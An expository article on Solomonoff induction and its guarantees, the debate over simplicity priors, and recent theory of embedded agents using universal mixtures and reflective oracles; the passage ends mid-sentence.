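# Simplicity priors over computable universes, and why neural networks are hard to train to match them

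## Predicting a sequence by weighing possible programs

Solomonoff induction is an idealised method for predicting how a sequence will continue. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964. It starts from every computer program that could be producing the sequence, gives shorter programs a higher initial probability, and revises those probabilities as each new symbol arrives. No computer can run it in full. The neural networks behind chatbots also output a probability for each possible next symbol, but they learn to do this by training on large amounts of data, and it is unclear how close that training brings them to Solomonoff induction.

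Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) write in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that it is still an open problem how to train neural sequence models that robustly approximate Bayesian prediction from an Occam's razor prior. A neural sequence model is a network that takes in the symbols so far and outputs probabilities for the next one. Bayesian prediction assigns probabilities to many hypotheses about the source of the sequence and updates them as data arrives. The prior is the set of probabilities before any data, and an Occam's razor prior gives simpler hypotheses higher probability. A network approximates such a predictor if it outputs nearly the same probabilities, and it does so robustly if this also holds on data unlike its training data. Meulemans and colleagues want their agents' forecasts, which cover the agents' own actions as part of the universe they model, to stay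 accurate when the future stops resembling the recent past. A network fitted to old data is most likely to go wrong in that situation.

Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, review considerable evidence that trained networks behave like Bayesian predictors, but judge that the networks are still far from Solomonoff's ideal. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, attribute the gap to limited network capacity and imperfect optimisation, both of which persist even when training data are abundant.

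### Log loss and the Bayesian mixture

In the simplest version of the problem, the symbols are 0s and 1s, and they arrive one at a time. A sequence predictor is any rule that uses the symbols so far to assign a probability to each possible next symbol. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that this set-up is very general, since other learning problems can often be recoded in this form.

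Log loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to the symbol that then occurred, measured in bits. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, 1/4 gives two, 1/1024 gives ten, and zero gives an infinite loss. The losses along a sequence add up to minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the whole sequence, because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities. Apart from a small overhead, this total is also the length of the file that a compression scheme can produce using the predictor, so predicting well and compressing well are the same task.

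Total log loss can be misleading, because even a perfect predictor loses one bit per toss of a fair coin. Regret is the predictor's log loss minus that of the true source, so it measures only the loss that comes from not knowing the source.

Data alone never determine the next symbol. The sequence 111 fits the hypotheses "always 1" and "three 1s, then 0s forever" equally well, so a predictor's preference for one continuation must come from something other than the data. A Bayesian expresses this preference in the prior. On what Sterkenburg calls the Bayesian establishment view, rationality determines how to revise a prior but not which one to start from. Solomonoff's proposal is an attempt to specify that starting prior.

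The revising goes as follows. Write h for the history so far, x for a possible next symbol, and ν for a hypothesis, which gives x the probability ν(x | h). The Bayesian mixture, ξ, predicts x with probability

ξ(x | h) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(x | h)

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses and w(ν | h) is the posterior of ν, meaning its probability in light of h. Before any data, w(ν | h) is simply the prior. The prediction is an average of what all the hypotheses predict, and each counts in proportion to its current probability. Once x has arrived, every hypothesis gets a new weight:

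w(ν | hx) = w(ν | h) · ν(x | h) / ξ(x | h)

A hypothesis gains weight if it assigned the observed symbol a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it assigned a lower one. If it assigned zero, its weight becomes zero and stays there.

### Programs as hypotheses

The formula needs a list of hypotheses and a prior over them. Solomonoff drew both from the theory of computation. Its basic object is the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can reproduce the output of any other Turing machine when given its description and input, much as an interpreter runs any program written in its language. Choosing one universal machine therefore provides a language in which every computable process can be written.

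The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed machine. A string of a million 1s has a low K, because a short loop prints it. So does a string of the first million binary digits of π, although it looks like noise. A record of a million real coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million, because very few strings of that length can be produced by a much shorter program. But a program that simulates the coin can be very short, since it only has to copy random bits from its input to its output. Prediction depends on the complexity of the source, not the complexity of the particular sequence it emitted.

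The simplicity prior gives a hypothesis of complexity K a weight of about 2 to the power minus K. Each extra bit of program halves the weight, so a source that takes ten more bits to describe starts out about a thousand times less probable. 2 to the power minus K is also the chance that K tosses of a fair coin spell out a particular K-bit program. If no program is the beginning of another, a run of tosses can spell out at most one of them, so the weights add up to at most 1. Li and Teng divide each weight by the total to make the weights add up to exactly 1.

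*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) describes Solomonoff induction as this preference for short programs combined with Bayesian updating over all computable hypotheses. Including all of them matters as much as preferring short ones, because even a long program then starts with a tiny nonzero weight, and enough evidence can always give it the largest weight.

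Suppose a toy case has only three hypotheses, described in some small language. "Always 1" takes 2 bits to describe, while "alternate 1 and 0, starting with 1" and "fair coin" take 3 bits each. The raw weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1/2, so dividing by the total gives priors of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

| | Prior | After 1 | After 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1/2 | 4/7 | 8/9 |
| 1 and 0 in turn | 1/4 | 2/7 | 0 |
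| Fair coin | 1/4 | 1/7 | 1/9 |
| Probability that the next symbol is 1 | 7/8 | 9/14 | 17/18 |

The "always 1" and alternating hypotheses both give probability 1 to an opening 1, and the coin gives it 1/2, so the mixture gives it 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8. After the first 1, the posteriors of the three hypotheses are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The probability of another 1 is then 4/7 from "always 1", nothing from the alternating hypothesis and half of 1/7 from the coin, which makes 9/14. That is lower than 7/8 because the alternating hypothesis now predicts a 0. A second 1 rules out the alternating hypothesis and reduces the coin's posterior to 1/9, so the probability of a third 1 rises to 17/18.

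With equal priors of 1/3, the same data would have led to 1/2 after the first symbol and 9/10 after the second. The simplicity prior makes the largest difference early, when there is little data. If the 1s continue forever, the mixture's total log loss approaches but never exceeds one bit, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the prior 1/2 assigned to "always 1". Solomonoff proved a guarantee of this kind for every computable source.

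The toy predictor fails badly on the sequence 110110110... By the third symbol, the data have ruled out both deterministic hypotheses. Only the coin is left, and it keeps predicting 1/2, with a loss of one bit per symbol, no matter how clear the pattern becomes. The prior lacks what the literature calls a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true process zero weight, which updating cannot change. A fourth hypothesis could cover this sequence, but the next sequence might need a fifth. Including every computable process avoids this problem for any source that a program can describe.

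### How neural sequence models learn

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and contains no such list. The parameters usually start at random values. To train the network, a training program takes a batch of sequences from a large collection, has the network predict each symbol from the ones before it, and adds up the log loss. It then uses calculus to compute the gradient, which measures how much a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss. The training program moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with a new batch. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent, "stochastic" because each batch is a random sample of the data.

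*Nothing from Something* (2026), which studies whether a language model can discover the number zero, trained networks of 124 million parameters, the size of OpenAI's early language model GPT-2. Each run took 98,000 steps, and each step used 480 sequences of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). That comes to about 48 billion predicted tokens per run, which is small by industry standards.

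The boundaries between training sequences often have little to do with their content. In the *Modular TTT* (2026) experiments, the training software joined documents end to end into a single stream and cut it into pieces of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, so a piece could hold the end of one document and the start of an unrelated one. In standard training, the network carries information from earlier pieces into later ones only through its parameters.

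Meulemans and colleagues see the main difference between a trained network and the ideal in how each learns. Their Bayesian agent learns from one unbroken history, its whole life, and every observation updates the same set of posteriors by the same exact rule. A trained network learns in two ways. In-weight learning is the slow adjustment of the parameters by gradient descent during training, across all the training data. In-context learning happens within a single sequence, as the network adapts its predictions to what it has seen so far while its parameters stay fixed. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) illustrates the contrast with a network trained on the motion of one physical system, which typically predicts the motion of another badly. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can often work out the new rule from part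 of a sequence and apply it at once, if its training data were large and varied enough.

Suppose that every training sequence comes from a different biased coin. Gradient descent cannot store the bias of a coin that is not in the training data, but it can store a procedure for predicting that coin's tosses, such as counting the heads and tails so far and turning the counts into a forecast. The network has to hold the counts in its activations, the temporary values it computes as it processes a sequence. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) describes sequence models in this way. The parameters define a learning algorithm, and the activations hold the model it has fitted to the context. A network that imitated Solomonoff induction would therefore have to hold the prior implicitly in its parameters and the posterior in its activations.

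### Where a simplicity prior could come from

Nobody writes a prior into a network's parameters by hand, but the network can learn a preference for simple hypotheses from its training data. Take sixteen training sequences in the proportions of the toy example: eight of "always 1", four that alternate and four from a fair coin, two of which can be expected to start with a 1. Fourteen sequences then start with a 1, and in nine of those the second symbol is also a 1 (all eight of the constant ones and one from the coin). To minimise its log loss on such data, a network must therefore give a second 1 a probability of 9/14 after a first 1. This is the Bayesian prediction, even though nobody programmed Bayes' rule into the network. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) sets out the general argument, in which the frequencies of the sources in training act as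 the prior. Grau-Moya and colleagues accordingly proposed training networks on the output of random programs, where short programs appear more often than long ones.

A network's architecture, the layout of its units and connections, may also bias it towards some functions. A given layout can express some functions under many settings of the parameters and others under very few, so drawing the parameters at random favours the former even before training. The favoured functions may or may not be simple in Solomonoff's sense.

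Large networks usually have many parameter settings that fit the training data about equally well, and the one gradient descent reaches depends on the starting point, the step size and the noise from sampling batches. Engineers often add a penalty on large parameters, and *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping parameters small is already a strong preference for algorithmically simple solutions. Elmoznino and colleagues count such penalties, the choice of architecture and the tendencies of gradient descent as indirect ways of favouring simplicity, since none of them measures the length of a program.

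These influences are hard to separate in a finished model. With unlimited data and a network able to represent and learn any predictor, the data alone would determine the result. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that the network's own biases matter again when the data are finite. Genewein and colleagues consider it unresolved whether large language models handle seemingly new tasks because of the breadth of their training data or because of their architecture.

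## The simplicity prior and what it guarantees

The toy predictor weighed three hypotheses and failed when the data came from a fourth. Solomonoff's prior gives weight to every computable source, and it can be written in two standard ways. The first is the distribution of a machine's output when it runs random programs. The second lists the sources and weights each by its complexity.

### Random programs and weighted sources

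Imagine a universal machine that takes its program from coin tosses, one random bit after another. It has to be a monotone machine, which reads its input once from left to right and writes its output the same way, never erasing a symbol. The Solomonoff prior, M, is the probability distribution of what this machine writes. For a finite string s, M(s) is the probability that the output begins with s. A particular program p of ℓ(p) bits comes up with probability 2^−ℓ(p), so

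M(s) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p)

where the sum runs over the programs that make the machine write s, whatever it writes afterwards. (Each program counts only up to the bit that completes s, so no run of tosses counts twice.) M gives a string of a million 1s a fairly high probability, and a typical record of a million coin tosses one of roughly 2^−1,000,000.

*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) derives the same quantity by counting. It treats all programs of a fixed length as equally likely and finds the fraction whose output begins with s. As the length grows, this fraction rises to M(s). Regular strings get more weight without a separate assumption, because more programs produce them.

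The other definition extends the Bayesian mixture from three hypotheses to all computable ones:

ξ(s) = Σ w(ν) · ν(s), with w(ν) = 2^−K(ν)

Here ν(s) is the probability that source ν gives to the whole string s.

The two are linked by how a universal machine reads its input. The input starts with a header that identifies some other machine, and the universal machine then behaves as that machine would on the rest. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, group the random programs by header. A header of c bits comes up with probability 2^−c. The chosen machine then receives fresh random bits and writes according to its own output distribution, which is one of the sources ν. M is therefore a mixture of sources, each weighted by the probability of its header. Wood and colleagues also prove that, conversely, any mixture that gives every source a positive weight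 is the output distribution of some universal machine, provided that a program can approximate the weights from below. The two recipes thus define the same family of priors. On a given machine, M and the mixture with weights 2^−K can still differ, but only by a constant factor.

Some programs write a few symbols and then compute forever without writing another, so M(s0) and M(s1) can add up to less than M(s). Mathematicians call such a distribution a semimeasure. No program can identify all of these programs in advance, so Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, made the theory rigorous around 1970 by including semimeasures in the list of sources. Wood and colleagues show that the missing share after n symbols is at least a constant times 2^−K(n), so it never reaches zero. Solomonoff also described a normalised version, which rescales the probabilities of 0 and 1 at every step so that they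 add up to 1. The missing probability does not invalidate the guarantee below, because one can treat it as a forecast of a third symbol, "stop", that never occurs.

### The proof

Suppose the data come from a computable source μ of complexity K, so its prior weight w(μ) is 2^−K. The predictor knows neither μ nor K.

The mixture ξ(s) is a sum of terms, none of them negative, and one of the terms is w(μ) · μ(s). The sum cannot be smaller than that term:

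ξ(s) ≥ w(μ) · μ(s) for every string s

This property is called dominance, and the prior's other guarantees follow from it. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* states the same inequality for M, with weight 2^−K.

Divide by ξ(s) and w(μ), and take base-2 logarithms:

log₂ (μ(s) / ξ(s)) ≤ log₂ (1 / w(μ)) = K

The left-hand side is the mixture's regret on s, which never exceeds K bits, however long s is. We have not yet taken any average, so the inequality holds for every individual sequence, including very unlucky ones.

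Now average over the sequences that μ generates. The average of the log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of ξ from μ, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Like total log loss, the total divergence is a sum with one term per symbol. With natural logarithms, the term for the symbol after history h is

d(h) = Σ μ(x | h) · ln (μ(x | h) / ξ(x | h))

where the sum runs over the possible next symbols x. Changing from base-2 to natural logarithms multiplies the limit by ln 2, about 0.693, so the expected terms add up to at most K ln 2.

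The last step turns divergence into squared error, through the inequality

Σ (μ(x | h) − ξ(x | h))² ≤ d(h)

For example, if the true probability of a 1 is 0.5 and the mixture assigns it 0.6, the squared errors for the two symbols add up to 0.02 and d(h) is 0.0204. The two-symbol case is a textbook result. Hutter's *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* extends it to any finite alphabet by merging the symbols into two groups, those the mixture gives too little probability and those it gives too much. This works because merging never increases the divergence.

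Chaining these inequalities gives the main guarantee. The expected squared difference between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones, summed over all symbols and time steps, is at most K ln 2. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* credits the first bound of this kind to Solomonoff, who published it 14 years after the theory.

### What the bound amounts to

If K is 100 bits, the total squared error over an infinite sequence is at most 69.3. Because the total is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero, so with probability 1 the mixture's predictions converge to those of the true source. The bound also limits how often the mixture can be far off. When the symbols are 0 and 1, a forecast that misses by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the total, so on average the mixture makes fewer than 3,500 misses of that size over the whole sequence. For misses of 0.01, the limit is about 347,000.

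The guarantee is stronger for a deterministic source. A predictor that always guesses the likelier symbol is wrong only when it gave the correct one a probability of 1/2 or less, which adds at least one bit of log loss. The true source has zero log loss, so the mixture can lose at most 100 bits in total and make at most 100 wrong guesses. With a noisy source, even a predictor that knows μ keeps making mistakes. Hutter's paper on nonbinary sequences bounds how many more the mixture makes. If the predictor that knows μ has 10,000 expected errors, the mixture has at most about 1,740 more, and at a million expected errors, at most about 16,700 more. The excess can keep growing, but it becomes a smaller share of the total.

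These are averages, but large overruns are rare. Hutter cites a result that the total squared Hellinger distance, a closely related measure, exceeds K ln 2 by 20 or more with probability below 1 in 20,000.

The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. After a sequence of n 1s, M's probability that the next symbol is 0 is 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor. This probability falls as n grows, but it jumps whenever n has a short description. M therefore gives a break in the pattern a higher probability after 2^20 symbols than after a typical number nearby. Hutter concedes that this looks odd, but points out that some things do happen at round numbers, such as the software failures that people expected on 1 January 2000. Because the total error is bounded, such jumps cannot be large or frequent for long.

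The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Suppose every observation is the same picture, which takes a million bits to describe. K is then about a million, so the bound allows hundreds of thousands of errors, even though the first picture contains nearly all the information about the source. Hutter gives a sharper bound on future errors after n observations, which replaces K with the complexity of the source given those observations, plus K(n). After one picture, that sum is a small constant.

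### Sources that change

The proof above does not assume independent draws from one fixed distribution, which many results in statistics use to make frequencies converge. It also does not require a stationary source, one whose statistics stay the same over time, as some results that allow dependence do. Dominance is a statement about whole strings, and the split into one term per symbol uses only the definition of conditional probability, which holds for every distribution. The true probability μ(x | h) may therefore depend on the entire history and on the time. Hutter states in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* that he makes no structural assumptions about the sources.

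A coin might land heads 90% of the time until some toss within the first million, and 20% of the time from then on. This counts as one source, and its program has to contain the number of the toss where the switch happens. Apart from a constant, writing that number in a form that marks its own end takes at most about 29 bits, so the switch adds about 20, once, to the limit on total squared error. The guarantee doesn't apply to a source that switches infinitely often at times that follow no rule, because that source has no finite program. It does apply to a program that picks its switching times at random, because regret then compares the mixture with a source whose program doesn't contain the times either.

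The mixture still has a guarantee when no program generates the data, because the dominance inequality doesn't require μ to be the true distribution. The inequality holds for any computable predictor ρ, so on every sequence the mixture's log loss is at most K(ρ) bits more than ρ's. Sterkenburg distinguishes reliability, which holds if the world is computable, from optimality relative to all computable predictors, which holds whatever the world is like. For example, if a coin's bias is an uncomputable number, the usual statistical method of averaging over all possible biases has a regret that grows with the logarithm of the number of tosses, and the mixture does as well up to a constant.

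### The choice of machine

K depends on which universal machine serves as the reference language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. Any universal machine can run another's programs once it has an interpreter, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of an interpreter, whatever the object. If the interpreter takes 1,000 bits, a source with a K of 100 bits on one machine has a K of at most 1,100 bits on the other, and the limit on squared error rises from 69.3 to 762. That limit is still finite, so the predictions still converge.

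For any two machines fixed in advance, the difference per symbol becomes negligible as the sequence gets longer. But Sterkenburg notes that if the sequence is chosen first, its complexity can differ between two machines by any amount. For example, someone could design a machine that prints a particular encyclopedia whenever its input starts with a 0. The Solomonoff prior based on that machine would give the encyclopedia a probability of at least 1/2 before any data. Hutter accepts that predictions for sequences shorter than a typical interpreter can be arbitrary.

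A bad choice of universal machine makes a passive predictor need more data, but it can permanently harm an agent that acts. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that this harm can occur for AIXI, an idealised agent that chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under a universal mixture over environments. Their "dogmatic" prior puts about half its weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows one particular policy, and gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. The agent therefore follows the policy unless the policy's expected future reward is close to zero. While the agent complies, this environment and the ordinary mixture predict exactly the same observations, so Bayes' rule never lowers the environment's weight. The policy can be any computable one, including one whose score is close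 to the lowest possible. In one of their examples, the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and the prior keeps it following a policy that gets one bit in three right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

A machine with such a prior doesn't have to look very strange. If the agent stays obedient as long as it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, an interpreter for the ordinary machine is only about ten bits long on the dogmatic one. Those ten bits would add about 7 to a passive predictor's limit on squared error, but they can permanently ruin an agent, because its beliefs determine which evidence it sees.

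No accepted rule singles out a natural machine. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller to weight universal machines by how easily the others simulate them. He looked for a stable distribution and found that none exists. If we instead require a machine to have a short interpreter on some standard machine, we still have to choose the standard machine. Hutter proposes putting everything already known, in effect all of science, in front of the sequence. The combined string is long, so the choice among reasonable machines matters less.

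In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), the philosopher Sven Neth objects to relying on the long run in this way. The ideal predictor is incomputable, so anyone who wants to use it has to use a computable approximation, and different approximations do not always converge to the same predictions. Convergence in the limit therefore answers the worry about the choice of machine only for the incomputable predictor, not for the approximations people can run.

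### Does the prior justify Occam's razor?

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, like most of the literature, presents the universal prior as a formal instantiation of Occam's razor. Hutter goes further in *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011), describing science itself as the application of the razor, on the grounds that simple explanations are more likely to predict correctly. People tend to confuse three different claims here.

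Every prior over an infinite list of hypotheses must favour some of them, because the weights add up to at most 1. No more than 1,000 hypotheses, for example, can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more. There are only finitely many programs below any given length, so the total weight of all programs longer than L must shrink towards zero as L grows. In this weak sense, every prior penalises complexity. But a prior can still give half its weight to a single program a billion bits long, and this argument doesn't determine which hypotheses should come first.

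The guarantee neither assumes nor supports the factual claim that the world is simple. If the source of our observations has a K of a billion bits, the theorem still holds, but its limit on the total squared error is 693 million, which is too large to be useful. One possible argument for simplicity is that nature resembles a machine running on random input, which would make simple patterns more common. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) examines machines that are too weak to be universal, which may be a better model of physical processes, and finds a looser link between simplicity and probability. In one test with a finite-state machine, predictions based on simplicity were right only 63% of the time. The paper concludes that the case for preferring simple hypotheses in the physical world still stands but is somewhat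 weaker.

The main dispute is over whether simple hypotheses deserve more weight. Sterkenburg's 2026 survey argues that Solomonoff's theory does not establish that they do. The predictor is reliable because of dominance, which requires only that every source has some positive weight. The proof uses the value 2^−K only at the end, to put a number on the limit. Sterkenburg adds that the theory need not be described in terms of short programs, because the same family of priors results if the random input comes from almost any other computable distribution instead of fair coin tosses, and then a program's probability no longer tracks its length. Every probability distribution also corresponds to some code that gives likely things short names. Every predictor therefore gives more weight to what is simple in some language, so describing a predictor as biased toward simplicity is uninformative unless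 the language is specified.

Some of the best arguments for the simplicity prior rely only on its giving hypotheses positive weight. Hutter uses the example of the hypothesis that all ravens are black. If a statistician spreads belief evenly over every possible proportion of black ravens, a proportion of exactly 100% has a prior of zero, and seeing more black ravens can never raise it. After 1,000 black ravens, the probability that the next million will all be black is still only about 0.1%. If half the prior is placed on "all black" instead, that probability becomes 99.9%. This is a good reason to give special hypotheses some weight of their own, but not to rank them by length.

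Hutter's argument for the particular weights 2^−K, which he made in 2003 and 2007, long before the survey, concerns the size of the bound. Suppose that someone prefers another prior, w′, and that a short program computes it. One way to describe any source μ is to give that program and then name μ in the code that w′ defines, which takes about log₂(1/w′(μ)) bits. The shortest description of μ cannot be longer than this one, so

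K(μ) ≤ log₂(1/w′(μ)) + K(w′) + a constant

A rival prior that takes 50 bits to describe can therefore improve on the simplicity prior's guarantee by at most about 50 bits for any source, and it may do far worse. Hutter also notes that for most sources, a number of errors proportional to K is unavoidable.

Hutter's argument that no easily described prior beats 2^−K by much is sound. It partly addresses Sterkenburg's point, since dominance alone permits a weight so small that the guarantee would be worthless in practice. But K(w′), the length of the shortest program for the rival prior's weights, is measured on the chosen machine. By the theorem of Wood and colleagues, any rival that gives every source a positive weight, and whose weights a program can approximate, is the Solomonoff prior of some other machine. Its defender can therefore use the same argument to favor the rival. The argument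 doesn't explain why ease of description on this machine should be the standard.

Peter Grünwald, a statistician in Amsterdam, defends a version of Occam's razor that doesn't assume the world is simple. His paper *Lucky Ockham* treats the prior as a bet on where good predictions would be easiest to find. With 1,024 hypotheses of equal weight, the regret against the best of them is at most 10 bits. Moving half of the total weight to one hypothesis lowers the limit to 1 bit if that hypothesis proves best, and raises it to only about 11 bits if another does. These bounds hold whether or not the favoured hypothesis is best. The method works only when the favoured set is small, and Grünwald sees this as an objective element of the razor. No sensible prior can make all the second-degree polynomials simpler than all the first-degree ones, because there are inherently more second-degree polynomials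 to tell apart. Which small set to favour is still a choice, and he rejects the idea that the right prior could make it fully objective.

Sterkenburg also accepts Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes another of his works, which uses statistical learning theory to justify a preference for simplicity, likewise without assuming that the true or best hypothesis is simple. He objects to the idea that one universal prior could be right for every learner. He argues that any method people can actually run works well on some kinds of data and badly on others, and that the useful question is which kinds those are.

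## Universes that contain the predictor

A weather forecaster can leave herself out of her model because the weather does not depend on her forecast. A trader's model of her market has to include her to be accurate, because other traders try to guess what she will do, and their guesses move the prices she has to predict.

AIXI's hypotheses are environments, which are programs that take the history and the agent's latest action and give probabilities for the next observation, including any reward. None of these programs includes the agent's own policy, the rule it uses to pick actions. Meulemans and colleagues replace environments with universes. A universe is a single program that generates the whole history, including the agent's actions as well as its observations, so the program also describes the agent.

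The agent still updates by Bayes' rule, but now does so twice per turn, once after its own action and once after the observation that follows. The mixture predicts how likely the agent is to take each action and what it will observe if it does. The agent uses the predictions conditional on each available action to calculate expected reward, then takes the action with the highest. This requires the mixture to give every action nonzero probability, and including one universe in which everything happens at random ensures this.

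A version of the agent that uses less computation plans only one step ahead and relies on forecasts of its own behaviour for everything later. After seeing itself pick the better option many times, it predicts that it will keep doing so, and its plans then account for its own future improvement.

### Actions as evidence

Suppose that an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against another agent that may be running the same program. Each earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other nothing. The agent's prior over universes might look like this:

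| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 45% | 5% |
| Agent defects | 5% | 45% |

An agent with separate beliefs about itself and its environment keeps only the column totals. It thinks the other agent will cooperate with probability 1/2 whatever it does, so it expects a reward of 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting. An agent with beliefs about universes also updates on its own action. It thinks the other agent will match its move with probability 90%, so it expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting. With these payoffs, cooperating has the higher expected reward whenever the probability of matching moves exceeds 75%.

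Choosing in this way is known as evidential decision theory. Its main rival, causal decision theory, counts only what an action causes. The agent's move does not cause the other's, so under that theory it should defect even against an exact copy. Meulemans and colleagues adopt the evidential rule, partly because it permits this kind of cooperation and partly because today's sequence models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions. They argue that when an agent is part of the universe it models, its actions are never interventions from outside. A defender of causal decision theory can accept every number in the table and still reject the decision to cooperate.

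### The grain-of-truth problem

As with ordinary sources, a mixture that gives the true universe positive weight converges to it, in forecasts of the entire future as well as the next symbol. Agents whose mixtures all meet this condition therefore learn to predict one another accurately. In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer used this result to show that such agents, playing a repeated game, approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy.

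The condition is hard to meet. Suppose two players each have a list of strategies the other might use, and each computes a best reply to that list. The first player's best reply may not be on the second player's list. Adding it changes what the second player expects, and so may change their best reply, which may now be missing from the first player's list. Adding that one can restart the process. The players need a list that already contains the best replies to itself.

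The list of all computable processes does not have this property. Suppose a world contains a copy of Solomonoff's predictor and always produces the symbol to which the copy assigns the lower probability. That probability is at most 1/2, so the predictor loses at least one bit per symbol, and its total loss grows without limit. But if a program of K bits could generate this world, the total loss could not exceed K bits. So no program can generate it, even though the world consists of little more than the predictor.

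The same difficulty affects agents that do not set out to contradict anyone. A program can approximate the universal mixture from below, which is enough to put the mixture on its own list of hypotheses. But an agent that acts has to compare expected rewards, which depend on ratios of the mixture's probabilities, and lower bounds on a ratio's numerator and denominator don't show how large the ratio is. The agent is therefore harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so a universe with two such agents is on neither agent's list. Meulemans and colleagues point out that the convergence theorem then no longer applies. The agents may still predict each other well, but this is not guaranteed.

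### Reflective oracles

Computer scientists often study problems that no program can solve by imagining an oracle, a device that supplies the answers. The best-known oracle determines whether a given program will ever stop. It does not help here, because a universe containing agents with this oracle is not an ordinary program. Predicting that universe takes a stronger oracle, predicting a universe whose agents have the stronger oracle takes one stronger still, and so on without end.

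A reflective oracle avoids this hierarchy by answering questions about machines that consult the same oracle. Each question has the form "given this history, is the probability that machine M writes a 1 greater than p?" The oracle can answer at random when the true probability is exactly p, which prevents self-reference from causing a contradiction. For example, a "liar" machine could query the oracle about whether its own probability of writing a 1 is greater than 1/2, then write a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be false. If it answers with a fair coin toss, the liar writes a 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the random answer is consistent. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proved in 2015 that an oracle can be consistent in this way for all machines at once.

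An agent can use the oracle to find any probability it needs by repeated halving. It asks whether the probability is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the first answer. After ten questions, it knows the probability to within about a thousandth. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike proved that an agent that plans optimally with a mixture over all reflective-oracle machines is itself such a machine, so its hypotheses include worlds with other agents as powerful as itself. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) showed that some reflective oracles are limit computable, meaning a program can make guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, although it can never tell when they have settled. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extended the result to an agent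 with consistent beliefs about its own policy, and Meulemans and colleagues extended it to agents whose hypotheses are universes.

A reflective oracle departs from Solomonoff's theory when a machine might run forever without writing anything. The oracle has to assign the missing probability to a next bit of 0 or 1, and the choice is arbitrary. Meulemans and colleagues therefore constructed the reflective universal inductor, a universal mixture over machines that can query an oracle about the mixture's own predictions. Machines that never write anything add nothing to this mixture. The researchers proved that such a mixture exists for every universal prior that a program can approximate from below, but not that it is unique. The inductor requires all agents to have the same prior, whereas one reflective oracle can serve agents with different priors. It also requires each machine to fix in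 advance how many queries it will make before writing its next bit. This rules out exact planning over an unlimited future, although the agents can get ever closer to it over time.

Both constructions make the strong assumption that all agents consult the same oracle. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether its own probability of writing a 1 is above 1/2, then writes a 1 if the answer is "yes" and a 0 if it is "no". Either answer is consistent with what the machine then does. Two valid oracles can therefore disagree about this machine, and agents with different oracles could confidently make different predictions. The agents need to agree on an answer, much as drivers need to agree on a side of the road, and a shared oracle settles this before they interact. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the agreement as precomputed, and leave removing the assumption to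 future work.

They also acknowledge that their agents are incomputable, and that any neural approximation will probably violate the grain-of-truth condition, since it cannot represent a class of incomputable machines. Exact Bayesian updating is also generally infeasible. Nobody has shown whether predictions get slightly worse or fail altogether when the condition only nearly holds.

Even a perfect grain of truth guarantees only good forecasts of what actually happens, but an agent also needs to know what would have happened if it had acted differently. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for some choices of universal machine, an agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead never converges to the policy that is best by its own standards, even though its hypotheses include the truth. The proof builds on the dogmatic priors of Leike and Hutter. Beliefs about universes could make this failure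 worse, because the agent can treat its own departure from habit as evidence that it is in a universe with low rewards.

### Why the Solomonoff prior links an agent to its surroundings

The prior in the prisoner's dilemma table assigned a high probability to the two agents being alike. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a simplicity prior over universes always contains such links between agents. A universe in which two agents share a long piece of code has a shorter description than one in which they have nothing in common, because its program needs to include the shared code only once.

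They measure the link by comparing the prior weight of a universe with the weight it would have if the agent's policy and the environment were independent. The base-2 logarithm of that ratio is roughly

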